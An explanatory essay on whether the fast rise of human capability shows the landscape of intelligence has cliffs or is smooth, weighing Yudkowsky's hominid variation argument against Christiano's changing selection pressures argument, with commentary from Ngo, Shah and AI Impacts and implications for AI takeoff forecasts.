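# Does the historical growth of human capability show whether the landscape of intelligence is smooth or has cliffs?

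## What does it mean for the landscape of intelligence to be smooth or to have cliffs?

The human and chimpanzee lines split from a common ancestor 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). This is a short time in evolution, since animals have existed for more than 500 million years. In that time, one line led to chimpanzees, which crack nuts with stones, and the other to humans, who farm, write and build cities. AI forecasters have long argued over what kind of change could produce this difference so quickly.

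On the cliff hypothesis, a small change in brain design somewhere between ape and human brought a very large gain in capability. On the smooth hypothesis, every small change brought a small gain, and many of these gains accumulated over a few million years. The dispute matters for AI because developers also improve their systems step by step. If a small step can bring a very large gain, a modest upgrade could turn a harmless system into a dangerous one, with no intermediate systems to learn from. Otherwise, each system is a fair guide to the next. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of one long debate, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists. Its examples are the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a gradualist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a catastrophist who expects a phase transition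 at around human level.

AI companies have based safety policies on the assumption that the landscape is smooth or that it has cliffs. OpenAI used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) as a single discontinuous moment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that in such a world it makes sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, which is why the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It later came to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base their whole plan on what they call approximate continuity, which allows them to test safeguards on each generation of models and prepare only for capabilities they can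 already foresee. Their plan can tolerate surprises that are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and too small to take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step. They argue that without some such limit on surprises, adequate protection would become impractical.

### Slopes, steps and cliffs

The *landscape of intelligence* is the map from each possible design of a mind to that design's capability. Here, an animal's design is its genome, and an AI system's design is its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. We can picture the designs spread over a plain, with similar designs close together and the height of the ground showing capability. The actual landscape has millions of dimensions, but that difference doesn't matter here. A *step* is a move from one design to a nearby one, such as a mutation or a slight adjustment of the weights.

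On a *smooth* landscape, a small change in design always makes a small change in capability. A *cliff* is a place where a small change in design makes a very large change in capability. A steep slope is still smooth because, although each step gains a lot compared with steps elsewhere, a smaller step would gain less.

Genomes and neural networks have separate landscapes. Even a proven cliff between apes and humans would be evidence about AI only to the extent that the two landscapes resemble each other, which is a further assumption.

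Whether something counts as a cliff depends on the size of the step. Suppose that ten small changes of design together raise capability from 1 to 1,024, in some unit. They could do so in either of these ways:

| Changes made so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on a steep slope | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Capability with a cliff at the seventh change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

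Making all ten changes at once raises capability from 1 to 1,024 on both landscapes, so the total doesn't show which landscape it was. Making them one at a time does, because each change doubles capability on the slope, while on the cliff one change produces the whole gain and the other nine do nothing. We can therefore test for a cliff by dividing a step in half and measuring the gain from each half. On a slope both halves contribute, while on a cliff the whole gain comes from one half, however many times the division is repeated. Genetic change can't be divided more finely than a single mutation, so a cliff there would be one mutation, or a handful, with an effect that normally takes thousands.

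The scale for capability also matters. In the upper row, the first change adds 1 unit and the tenth adds 512, so someone reading raw units might call the tenth change a cliff, but on a scale that counts doublings the row is a straight line, with one doubling per change. In the lower row, a different scale can make the cliff look taller or shorter, but any scale that ranks the more capable design higher will put the whole rise at the seventh change.

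*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term prospects of AI, finds no good global metric for comparing the cognitive ability of different organisms. Brain size, problems solved in a laboratory and the number of tools in use are all possible measures, but we have no reason to expect them to follow the same curve.

Some AI metrics show a leap when the underlying skill has improved only moderately. Suppose a test has ten-word answers, only a perfect answer scores, and a model gets each word right with the same probability, independently of the others. A model that is right on 80% of words then passes 11% of the time, and one that is right on 98% passes 82% of the time. Shah and colleagues cite research which found that many apparent leaps in language models arose on all-or-nothing metrics like this, and that scores with partial credit gave smoother curves.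 They rightly don't treat this as settling the matter, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, and researchers may only think of the smooth alternative after the surprise has happened.

### Sudden changes that are not cliffs

A cliff is a sudden change in capability as the design changes. People arguing about human evolution often confuse cliffs with two other kinds of sudden change.

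A *jump* is a sudden rise in measured capability over time, and it may or may not come from a cliff. The capability a species or technology gains in a given period is the gain per uphill step multiplied by the number of uphill steps it takes. A cliff raises the gain per step. But the same jump can appear on an even slope if the steps start to come faster, or if a search that had been moving sideways starts to climb.

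The other is the outcome that capability produces, such as population, technology and power over other species. A *threshold effect* is a large change in outcome when a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical value. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of boats, which may improve a little every year until a slightly better one reaches the next island and gives its owners a second place to live. Cities could likewise have become possible when gradually improving human capability passed a threshold. This is presumably why AI Impacts says that the record of human success suggests discontinuous progress "in returns, if not in intelligence itself".

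AI Impacts doubts that thresholds of this kind often produce jumps in value in technology. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went just over 500 metres per second, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the cost would cancel most of the gain. This argument assumes that somebody can foresee the threshold and spend money on reaching it. Natural selection can't do that, because it favours whatever reproduces better now. So even if the argument holds for technology, it gives little reason to rule out threshold effects in human evolution.

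### What climbs the landscape

An *optimisation process* is whatever searches the landscape for better designs. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly that process pushes towards a given trait per unit of time. Biologists call this selection pressure.

Offspring differ slightly from their parents through mutation and the reshuffling of parental genes, and under natural selection the variants that leave more descendants become more common in the population. The steps are small because a child's genome has to stay close to its parents' genomes to work at all. Natural selection favors intelligence only where intelligence helps an animal reproduce.

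Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, also moves in small steps, but along every dimension at once. The training program calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the system's error, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose what counts as error and how long the steps are.

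Human researchers can take much larger steps, such as replacing an architecture, inventing a new training method, or giving the next model ten times the computing power, without building the designs in between. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique could produce a discontinuous improvement over existing systems, though they consider this unlikely. Such an improvement would be only weak evidence of a cliff, because a large step up a smooth slope also gains a lot of height. A large gain from a few very small steps would be much stronger evidence.

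Whether growth looks smooth also depends on how far apart the measurements are. Shah and colleagues point out that five measurements spread across many orders of magnitude of computing power can make smooth growth look discontinuous. Long gaps in a fossil record could have the same effect.

### Continuous, discontinuous and fast

Forecasters cannot inspect the landscape directly, so they usually define continuity by extrapolating past progress. Progress is *continuous* if it stays near the extrapolated trend and *discontinuous* if it lands far above it.

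AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. For example, suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large.

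Whether past progress looks discontinuous depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts studied the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors between 1637 and 1876. It found eleven moderate discontinuities when it treated progress as linear or exponential. When it fitted the same data with a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

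Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what capability is plotted against. Shah and colleagues define approximate continuity relative to the inputs to AI progress (computing power, research effort and data) and make no claim about calendar time. If AI systems took over most AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capability might then rise sharply over time but stay on its old trend relative to research effort, and by their definition progress would still be continuous. Their definition is closer to the question of cliffs than one based on calendar time, because it tries to remove the effect of changes in inputs. It still doesn't measure the landscape directly, because an extra unit of research effort is not a step of fixed size.

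Whether progress is fast is a separate question from whether it is continuous. A capability that doubles every month for ten years grows extremely fast but continuously. If a capability stands still for fifty years and then rises by a fifth overnight, its growth is discontinuous, but slow by almost any standard. Writers on AI often blur this distinction by saying "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI is already helping to produce the next. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the label "continuous, but fast" for hyperbolic growth and applies it to the world economy over the last 10,000 years. The industrial revolution lies on a single accelerating curve, though it seems to come out of nowhere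 on a scale of millennia.

Companies also blur the difference between smooth progress and slow progress. When OpenAI announced that it now expected a continuous process, MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticized the statement for leaving the expected pace of development unclear. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes the "consistent returns to scaling" that it saw in several research projects around 2017, and in the same essay warns that no one is prepared for a "continued rapid rise in machine intelligence". Both can be true, because steady returns on a quickly growing input are enough to produce a rapid rise.

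### When evidence discriminates

A fast rise in human capability fits the cliff hypothesis well, but that is not yet a reason to believe in cliffs. One also has to ask how well it fits the alternative. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if there is a cliff) ÷ P(observation, if the landscape is smooth)

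Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under each. For illustration, someone might start at even odds and think that a rise as fast as the human one had an 80% chance of happening on a landscape with a cliff and a 20% chance on a smooth one. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of a cliff, or a probability of 80%. If the rise also had an 80% chance on a smooth landscape, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change, even though the cliff hypothesis would predict the rise just as well as before.

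The ratio also depends on which observation we use. That humans built cities within six million years is an observation about outcomes, and threshold effects or knowledge accumulated over generations could explain part of it. Evidence that individual reasoning ability rose tenfold within a few hundred generations would tell us more about the landscape, because it would track capability over time, but it would be far harder to establish from bones and stone tools.

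Most of the dispute over human evolution is about the size of this ratio. According to the *hominid variation argument* ("hominid" is the older word for members of the human line, now usually called hominins), the ratio is well above 1, because so short an evolutionary distance should not produce so large a difference unless there is a cliff on the way. According to the *changing selection pressures argument*, it is close to 1, because evolution began to select for the relevant abilities late, and once it did, they would have risen fast even on a smooth landscape.

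## Why would a rapid rise in human capability point to cliffs?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks debating online how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole world economy, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve so quickly that everyone else fell behind, an event often called "foom". MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Human evolution mattered to both because it is the only known case of intelligence like ours appearing.

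The hominid variation argument can be pieced together from two of Yudkowsky's posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and *Hard Takeoff* (2008):

1. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees.
2. Their designs lie close together on the landscape. The two lines split a few million years ago, share about 95% of their DNA and have brains of much the same gross anatomy.
3. The optimisation process was steady. Natural selection pushed on hominin brains with roughly constant pressure.
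4. If a steady process suddenly gains capability faster, it has reached steeper ground on the landscape.
5. Therefore, somewhere between ape and human, a few small changes of design brought a very large gain.

Yudkowsky then suggests that AI designs may have a similar region, where a few final tweaks turn a passable system into an astonishing one. He concedes that none of this might apply to systems that programmers build.

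The argument depends heavily on selection pressure having stayed constant, because stronger selection would have sped up the rise on a smooth landscape too. Yudkowsky pictures someone walking at a steady pace who comes to a staircase, where each improvement puts the next within reach. His example, which he offers as a guess, starts with the ability to model other individuals. This led to better self-modelling, which supported recursion (putting ideas inside other ideas), which made language possible. Language led to politics, which strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. But that last step undercuts the assumption of constant pressure, because it makes selection stronger as well as making the landscape steeper.

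In *Hard Takeoff*, he writes that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, because a few million years leaves room for a good deal of complex adaptation, and the gap could be the sum of many improvements. He cites the similarity of the two brains and the sudden sophistication of human artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago as evidence for a threshold.

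Yudkowsky also points out that the last change must have been an addition to a working mind, since all our ancestors had brains that worked well enough for them to survive and breed. It can't have been like fitting the last gear into a machine, which may not run at all without it. The addition may have been reflection, the brain's ability to model and control itself. Or perhaps our ancestors became more curious and put the brainpower they already had to new uses. If it was curiosity, he would expect no such leap in AI, but he would expect AI to be more effective at early stages than hominin history suggests.

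### Small steps on steep ground

One can also leave out the constant pressure and argue from the size of evolution's steps. These steps are small, so a population can move only a short way across the landscape in each generation, however strongly selection favours intelligence. Let *d* be the longest such move, *n* the number of generations and *G* the total gain in capability. Then:

average slope ≥ G ÷ (n × d)

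If capability rose a lot in few generations, the landscape must have been steep, however strong selection was. If selection for intelligence began late, the landscape would have to be even steeper, because the rise took place over fewer generations.

AI developers might meet more of this steep ground than evolution did. They take larger steps, so they could cross a whole steep stretch between one system and the next. They also aim more or less directly at capability, which natural selection does not. A search that always takes the steepest way up towards capability will probably meet more steep ground than a search for something else.

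That conclusion is uncertain because selection for reproduction may have led our ancestors through an unusually steep region that a direct search for capability would miss, and nobody knows the landscape well enough to say. Our own case also isn't a random sample. As Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a planet where intelligence never evolves has nobody on it to observe the failure. So the small steps of evolution are weak evidence for sudden gains in AI. They are even weaker evidence for cliffs, because the formula bounds only the average slope, and a long steep slope can satisfy that bound as well as a cliff can.

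### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky makes a more recent version of the argument, based on thresholds, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Our brains are three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring. These differences evolved through small changes, yet an enormous gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. The supplement treats this as evidence of at least one threshold effect, which it compares to a nuclear chain reaction.

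When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. The first reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* contrasts this with 0.9994. Here is what each value does to 1,000 neutrons over 10,000 rounds, if none come in from outside:

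| Multiplication factor | 0.9994 | 1.0000 | 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons after 10,000 rounds | 2.5 | 1,000 | about 400,000 |

A change of about a tenth of a per cent in *k* makes a 160,000-fold difference to the outcome because its small effect compounds over ten thousand repetitions. But the underlying physics is smooth. A little more uranium raises *k* a little, and the neutrons behave as they did before. Half the change multiplies the outcome by about 400, and the other half multiplies it by about 400 again, so there is no cliff.

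The comparison therefore supports jumps better than it supports cliffs. Individual minds may have improved gradually while something they produced, perhaps shared knowledge, began to grow faster than people lost it. The supplement suggests that the threshold could have been communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of many factors, or something nobody has thought of.

A threshold effect in AI could be as dangerous as a cliff, because a slightly better system could have vastly larger effects. A threshold might be easier to foresee, though. Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago experiment, calculated beforehand that the reactor would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. He could do this because he understood neutrons and uranium, but Yudkowsky stresses that we have no comparable understanding of minds. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement presents thresholds as a reason to act early.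 The book's main claim, that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds.

The size of the human brain also suggests that more hardware should make AI disproportionately better, if a brain three or four times larger made most of the difference. The supplement lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, on an unofficial estimate, which is about five fourfold increases in four years. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached any given level of performance, so the gain would not be left for a sudden upgrade.

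Yudkowsky himself thought in 2013 that brain size explained little of the difference. He argued that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so human evolution would have taken much less time if it had only required enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information.

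### Returns that did not diminish

In the same 2013 report, Yudkowsky also asks whether each improvement to the hominin brain took more selection than the one before. He finds no sign of this in the hominin record, and thinks intelligence rose in proportion to the selection that went into it, or moderately faster. In many areas of computing, by contrast, a fixed gain in performance can require ten times the computing power. If minds in general were like that, an AI that tried to improve itself would soon stall.

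Yudkowsky begins by noting that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the second advance had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken 32 million years. He anticipates the objection that these are just three named points in the fossil record, and that the two advances may not be equal in size. He answers that changes in throat shape, tools, campfires and brain size all look roughly linear over time, or a little faster than linear. This is an impression, and he admits that it is hard to quantify.

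His argument from energy is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or to muscle. Selection should balance these uses until an extra unit of energy helps reproduction about equally in each. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and further thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the energy elsewhere. Instead, hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

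This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns while brains were growing, but it doesn't show how large the returns were. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that brains grew without any better algorithms because food became easier to get, which would have made a large brain easier to fuel. More recently the returns may have levelled off. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for brain size as such in very recent evolutionary history.

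His other argument is that humans have no close competitors. If returns diminished strongly, a leader would slow down and the rest would catch up. Chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage (roughly, words without grammar) while hominins were slowly developing full grammar out of it. By contrast, he points out, none of the millions of poisonous species is far more poisonous than all the others.

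Suppose the human line had ten times as much selection for intelligence as the chimpanzee line. If capability rises in proportion to selection, humans end up ten times as capable as chimpanzees. If it rises with the square root of selection, they end up about three times as capable.

The weakness of this argument is that selection may hardly have favoured intelligence in the chimpanzee line. If so, chimpanzees would have stayed behind humans whatever the returns to intelligence were. Closer competitors may also have existed and died out, as the Neanderthals did.

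Neither argument requires a cliff. Even if every unit of selection adds the same small amount of capability, brains will grow for as long as the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses, and a lineage that has undergone more selection will stay ahead of one that has undergone less. A landscape with a cliff could also produce both results, so neither result helps much in deciding between the hypotheses.

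Yudkowsky comes close to accepting this. He writes at one point of a "steady pressure from natural selection", but later in the report he says that selection on hominin intelligence almost certainly increased, perhaps by a lot, so we can't strongly conclude that successive mutations brought increasing returns. This removes most of the support that constant pressure gave his 2008 argument.

His forecast for AI still stands, because it doesn't depend on a cliff. *Hard Takeoff* compares two kinds of growth. When an outside process improves minds at a steady rate *m*, capability after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. When a mind improves itself, its rate of improvement depends on how capable it already is. In the simplest case *dy/dt = my*, so capability grows exponentially, as *y = e^(mt)*. A smooth landscape with steady returns would be enough to produce this exponential growth.

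### From millions of years to single mutations

None of this yet shows that any single step in the rise was large. The rise was fast in geological time, but a few million years contain a few hundred thousand generations, enough for a great many mutations to spread.

Yudkowsky gives formulas for a rough check. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations if it does. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations, enough for about 270 such mutations to spread one after another.

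If these mutations together made our ancestors a thousand times more capable, on any scale, each would have had to add only two or three per cent. If the true figure were a million times, each would have had to add about five per cent. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread far until the other is common, but independent mutations can spread at the same time. With ten spreading at a time, the thousandfold rise would take about 2,700 ordinary small steps up a smooth slope, each a mutation that added a quarter of a per cent.

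The same six million years could also contain a cliff. Perhaps 269 of the 270 mutations did nothing for capability and one multiplied it by a thousand. From the length of the period we can work out only the average gain per mutation, which is the same whether the gain was spread across many mutations or came from one.

A much shorter rise would be harder to explain on a smooth landscape. The best candidate would be the burst of sophisticated artefacts that Yudkowsky mentions. If it took 40,000 years, or 1,600 generations, even two mutations with a 3% advantage would not have had time to spread one after the other. A cliff would be a serious explanation if individual brains became vastly more capable in that time. But artefacts reflect what whole communities knew how to make, and communities can accumulate knowledge while their members' brains stay the same.

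## Could a smooth landscape have produced the same rise?

The hominid variation argument works only if natural selection favoured intelligence with roughly constant strength. Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 blog post that it did not. He was the first to make this argument, according to the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*. The name comes from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who quotes the post's central passage at length and criticises it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

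Christiano argues that the abilities that give humans such an advantage, such as inventing technology, doing science and building up culture, do little to help chimpanzees survive and breed. Selection on chimpanzees has therefore hardly favoured these abilities. When selection doesn't favour a skill, easy improvements to it can go unused for millions of years, so a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at these things.

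But what selection favours can also change. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that was once of little use may become valuable, and this can happen quickly. Selection then starts to favour improvements in the skill that it did not favour before. The skill rises fast even if each improvement is small, and a chart of it over time shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

Christiano's general rule is that an optimisation process makes continuous progress on whatever it selects for, while anything else can change abruptly. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind safety plan, illustrated this in 2020 with a student who wants to become a great physicist. The student needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and learns it quickly because of years spent studying physics. The student's ability in algebra would rise suddenly, without any unusual change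 in their ability in physics.

Christiano gives two reasons why animals faced little selection for abilities that later let one species take over the world. Selection doesn't favor a skill just because it will matter most to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation barely gains from doing so.

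He says AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so usefulness should improve without sudden breaks. He concedes that gradient descent often turns abruptly to a skill it had ignored, but he doesn't think the field of machine learning as a whole does this. He therefore expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be nothing like a chimpanzee. Because developers would have built it to be useful, it would almost certainly have been powerful enough to give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018.

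### How much evidence the argument removes

Christiano adds that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case. Take the earlier illustrative figures for the human rise, an 80% chance with a cliff and 20% on a smooth landscape. Suppose the 20% holds only if selection was constant, and that late selection would raise it to 80%. If *q* is the probability that selection turned to the relevant abilities late, then:

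P(rise, if the landscape is smooth) = 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

| Probability of late selection (*q*) | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rise on a smooth landscape | 20% | 26% | 50% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a cliff | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

So late selection doesn't have to be certain. Even odds on it are enough to remove most of the evidence for a cliff.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that theories often don't deserve a high prior if they explain away the few awkward data points we have. That is a fair warning in general, but he had written in 2013 that selection on hominin intelligence almost certainly increased. The remaining dispute is over how large the increase was and whether selection had improved these abilities much before then.

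### What humans are better at

AI Impacts makes a similar argument. It says evolution was optimising for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it is unclear to AI Impacts whether humans outdo earlier hominins by more than earlier hominins outdid less optimised animals. Science and cities count only if they helped people survive and have children at the time.

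If this doubt is justified, the great leap was in a measure that selection was not optimising. Someone who optimised for human-like success from the start should then be able to build a mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is humanlike but somewhat less capable than a human's. Evolution never produced such a creature because it was never selecting for that kind of success.

AI Impacts does not measure how well different species prosper, so this casts doubt on the hominid variation argument but does not refute it. AI Impacts says it could change its mind if individual humans proved radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures that evolution was plausibly optimising for, perhaps indirectly. It could also change its mind if human success turned out to come from individual ability rather than a new capacity to share innovations. Either finding would make late selection a much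 less convincing explanation.

Differences among living people are harder to explain with this argument. One reader pointed out to Christiano that the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, yet was far better at technical work than an average person. Christiano replied that his argument still applies but is a bit weaker, since evolution has come closer to optimising humans for technological aptitude than it did with chimpanzees. He is right to concede this, because two people share nearly all their genes. If a large difference in ability between them is inherited, a small change in design produced it, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Results in physics may exaggerate the difference, though, because a modest advantage in reasoning can determine whether someone ever finds a theory.

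### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Christiano's account is plausible only if evolution neglected something within reach. Ngo tests this on culture because a primitive form of culture is easier to describe than a primitive form of science. He thinks chimpanzees have pretty good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Nonhuman animals don't have even a simple language, and that includes parrots, which can pronounce words well.

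Ngo considers three explanations and gives very rough credences for which matters most. He puts 45% on the one that suits Christiano best, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Individuals might gain little from the first steps towards language, because it is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a speaker may lie or get nothing in return for honest information. But Ngo points out that many altruistic behaviours have overcome the same barriers, for example by starting among relatives and then spreading. If chimpanzees evolved altruism, it is puzzling that they didn't also evolve a primitive culture, which would be even more useful. He still gives this explanation the highest credence because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

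He gives a 40% probability that culture is of little use until a species is close to human level in other ways. It might help only once animals copy one another accurately enough or live in large groups. Ngo thinks this supports the idea that AI capabilities could increase quickly. But it would be a threshold effect rather than a cliff, because the other skills could improve gradually until culture became useful.

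The remaining 15% goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a species to acquire without human-like general and social skills. Human infants learn language very easily, and that ability may have evolved only after a long period of selection for other kinds of thinking. If so, AI developers might also find that some important skill improves rapidly once its prerequisites are in place, even if they had been working on that skill all along.

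Ngo's credences therefore favour Christiano's explanation over either rival, but not over the two together.

### Trying badly or not trying

Ngo had asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Shah replied that such changes obviously exist, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. Ngo then explained that he called changes simple if moderate selection for culture could produce them in a fairly short time, perhaps 100,000 years.

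Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until some of them build one. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees may already have evolved in a way that makes a sharp rise hard to avoid. He asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much more continuous than that of our ancestors. Ngo thought Christiano would say yes, but he leaned slightly towards no himself. Shah said yes, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture and didn't have to wait for a civilisation to appear.

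The breeding experiment is a good way to put the disagreement because the breeders select for the same thing throughout, so if progress were still sudden, a late change in selection could not be the reason. But nobody can carry out the experiment, so both answers are guesses.

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how to describe evolution's failure. Culture is eventually very good for reproduction, so Ngo thought one could equally say that evolution wasn't optimising for culture or that it was optimising badly for reproduction. If it was optimising badly, human researchers might fail in similar ways. Shah answered that evolution wasn't optimising for culture, which is different from optimising for it badly. He would expect continuous progress even from researchers as bad at optimising as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

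Shah granted that Ngo's description wasn't wrong, but he didn't find it useful for prediction. He asked Ngo whether a monkey born with a mutation that gave it a little primitive culture would have more children. If it wouldn't, selection wouldn't have favored the mutation, however valuable culture became later. Shah's framing makes the argument easier to test because it replaces a vague question about evolution's competence with one about reproductive success. If small gains in cultural skill had always led to more children, yet culture had still stayed primitive for millions of years, late selection would be the wrong explanation.

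### Are AI developers different from evolution?

Even if Christiano is right about chimpanzees, his forecast for AI requires developers to keep selecting for the abilities that matter. A commenter on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 response to him, objected that if evolution produced intelligence while optimising for something else, people can produce it too, especially if they are trying to.

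They can, but this does not make a sudden rise likely. People who look for intelligence on purpose will also build and improve its mediocre forms, which evolution had little reason to do. The objection is stronger for abilities that no developer is looking for. By Christiano's own rule, abilities that nobody optimises can change abruptly, and some of them may be dangerous.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers don't optimise for intelligence or usefulness directly. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that they have mostly used narrow proxies, and may be unable to measure intelligence itself until they have much better theories of it. Ngo calls the resulting problem *capabilities misspecification*, in which training produces abilities other than the ones its designers wanted. In his example, OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to predict text, which is easy to measure,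 and hoped that the skills it learned would generalise. If developers build AGI in the same way, its most important abilities could be by-products, as ours were.

Christiano's distinction between a single training process and the whole field is a partial answer. Gradient descent may select for text prediction, but developers compare the finished models and build on the useful ones. Ngo finds it plausible that this has worked so far, but he expects the problem to grow as systems generalise more widely in ways that nobody understands well. How well this selection works depends largely on how often developers compare models, because the comparison can't smooth out an abrupt change between one model and the next.

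Researchers may also overlook a simple and powerful idea for a long time. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of early neural networks, AI researchers dismissed the networks' potential. Ngo suspects that no one would have predicted that cultural learning could bring chimpanzees huge gains before seeing an example of it.

While an idea goes unnoticed, computing power continues to grow. Ngo distinguishes two ways in which this could matter:

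- If computing power and insight are *substitutes*, more of one makes up for less of the other. Steady growth in computing power then smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas.
- If they are *complements*, an insight is worth more when there is more computing power to use it with. An idea that would have brought a modest gain in one decade could bring a much larger one if nobody finds it until the next.

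In 2020 he tentatively guessed that AI had been moving from substitutes to complements, as researchers relied less on hand-coded knowledge of particular subjects. He added that people poorly understand the inner workings of neural networks, which makes it easier to miss an important idea.

Ngo also gives reasons to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. Researchers can study humans to see which abilities an AI might need. People can also do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with uneven abilities is still worth using, whereas a wild animal has to be good at everything its survival requires.

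Shah found it strange to expect more sudden progress from less competent researchers. He argued that better understanding leads to more fundamental insights, which can cause jumps, as nuclear physics did with the bomb. Ngo answered that it depends on the kind of incompetence. Researchers who are slow to notice a breakthrough let its potential build up, while those who are incapable of breakthroughs never cause a jump.

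Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano's argument needs both to be true, and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. A commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that an objection to a reply to an argument should not change anyone's view much, because at each level he becomes less confident that the dispute is about the right thing. The 15% figure is also weaker evidence against a smooth landscape than it appears, because adopting a long-neglected idea can be a large change of design, and a large change can bring a large gain without a cliff.

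### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in September 2021, first in a running commentary on the 2018 post and then in a conversation with him. He agrees that because evolution optimised neither chimpanzees nor humans to be general, generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people aim for it. But he thinks the human case still reveals something about the landscape that late selection can't explain.

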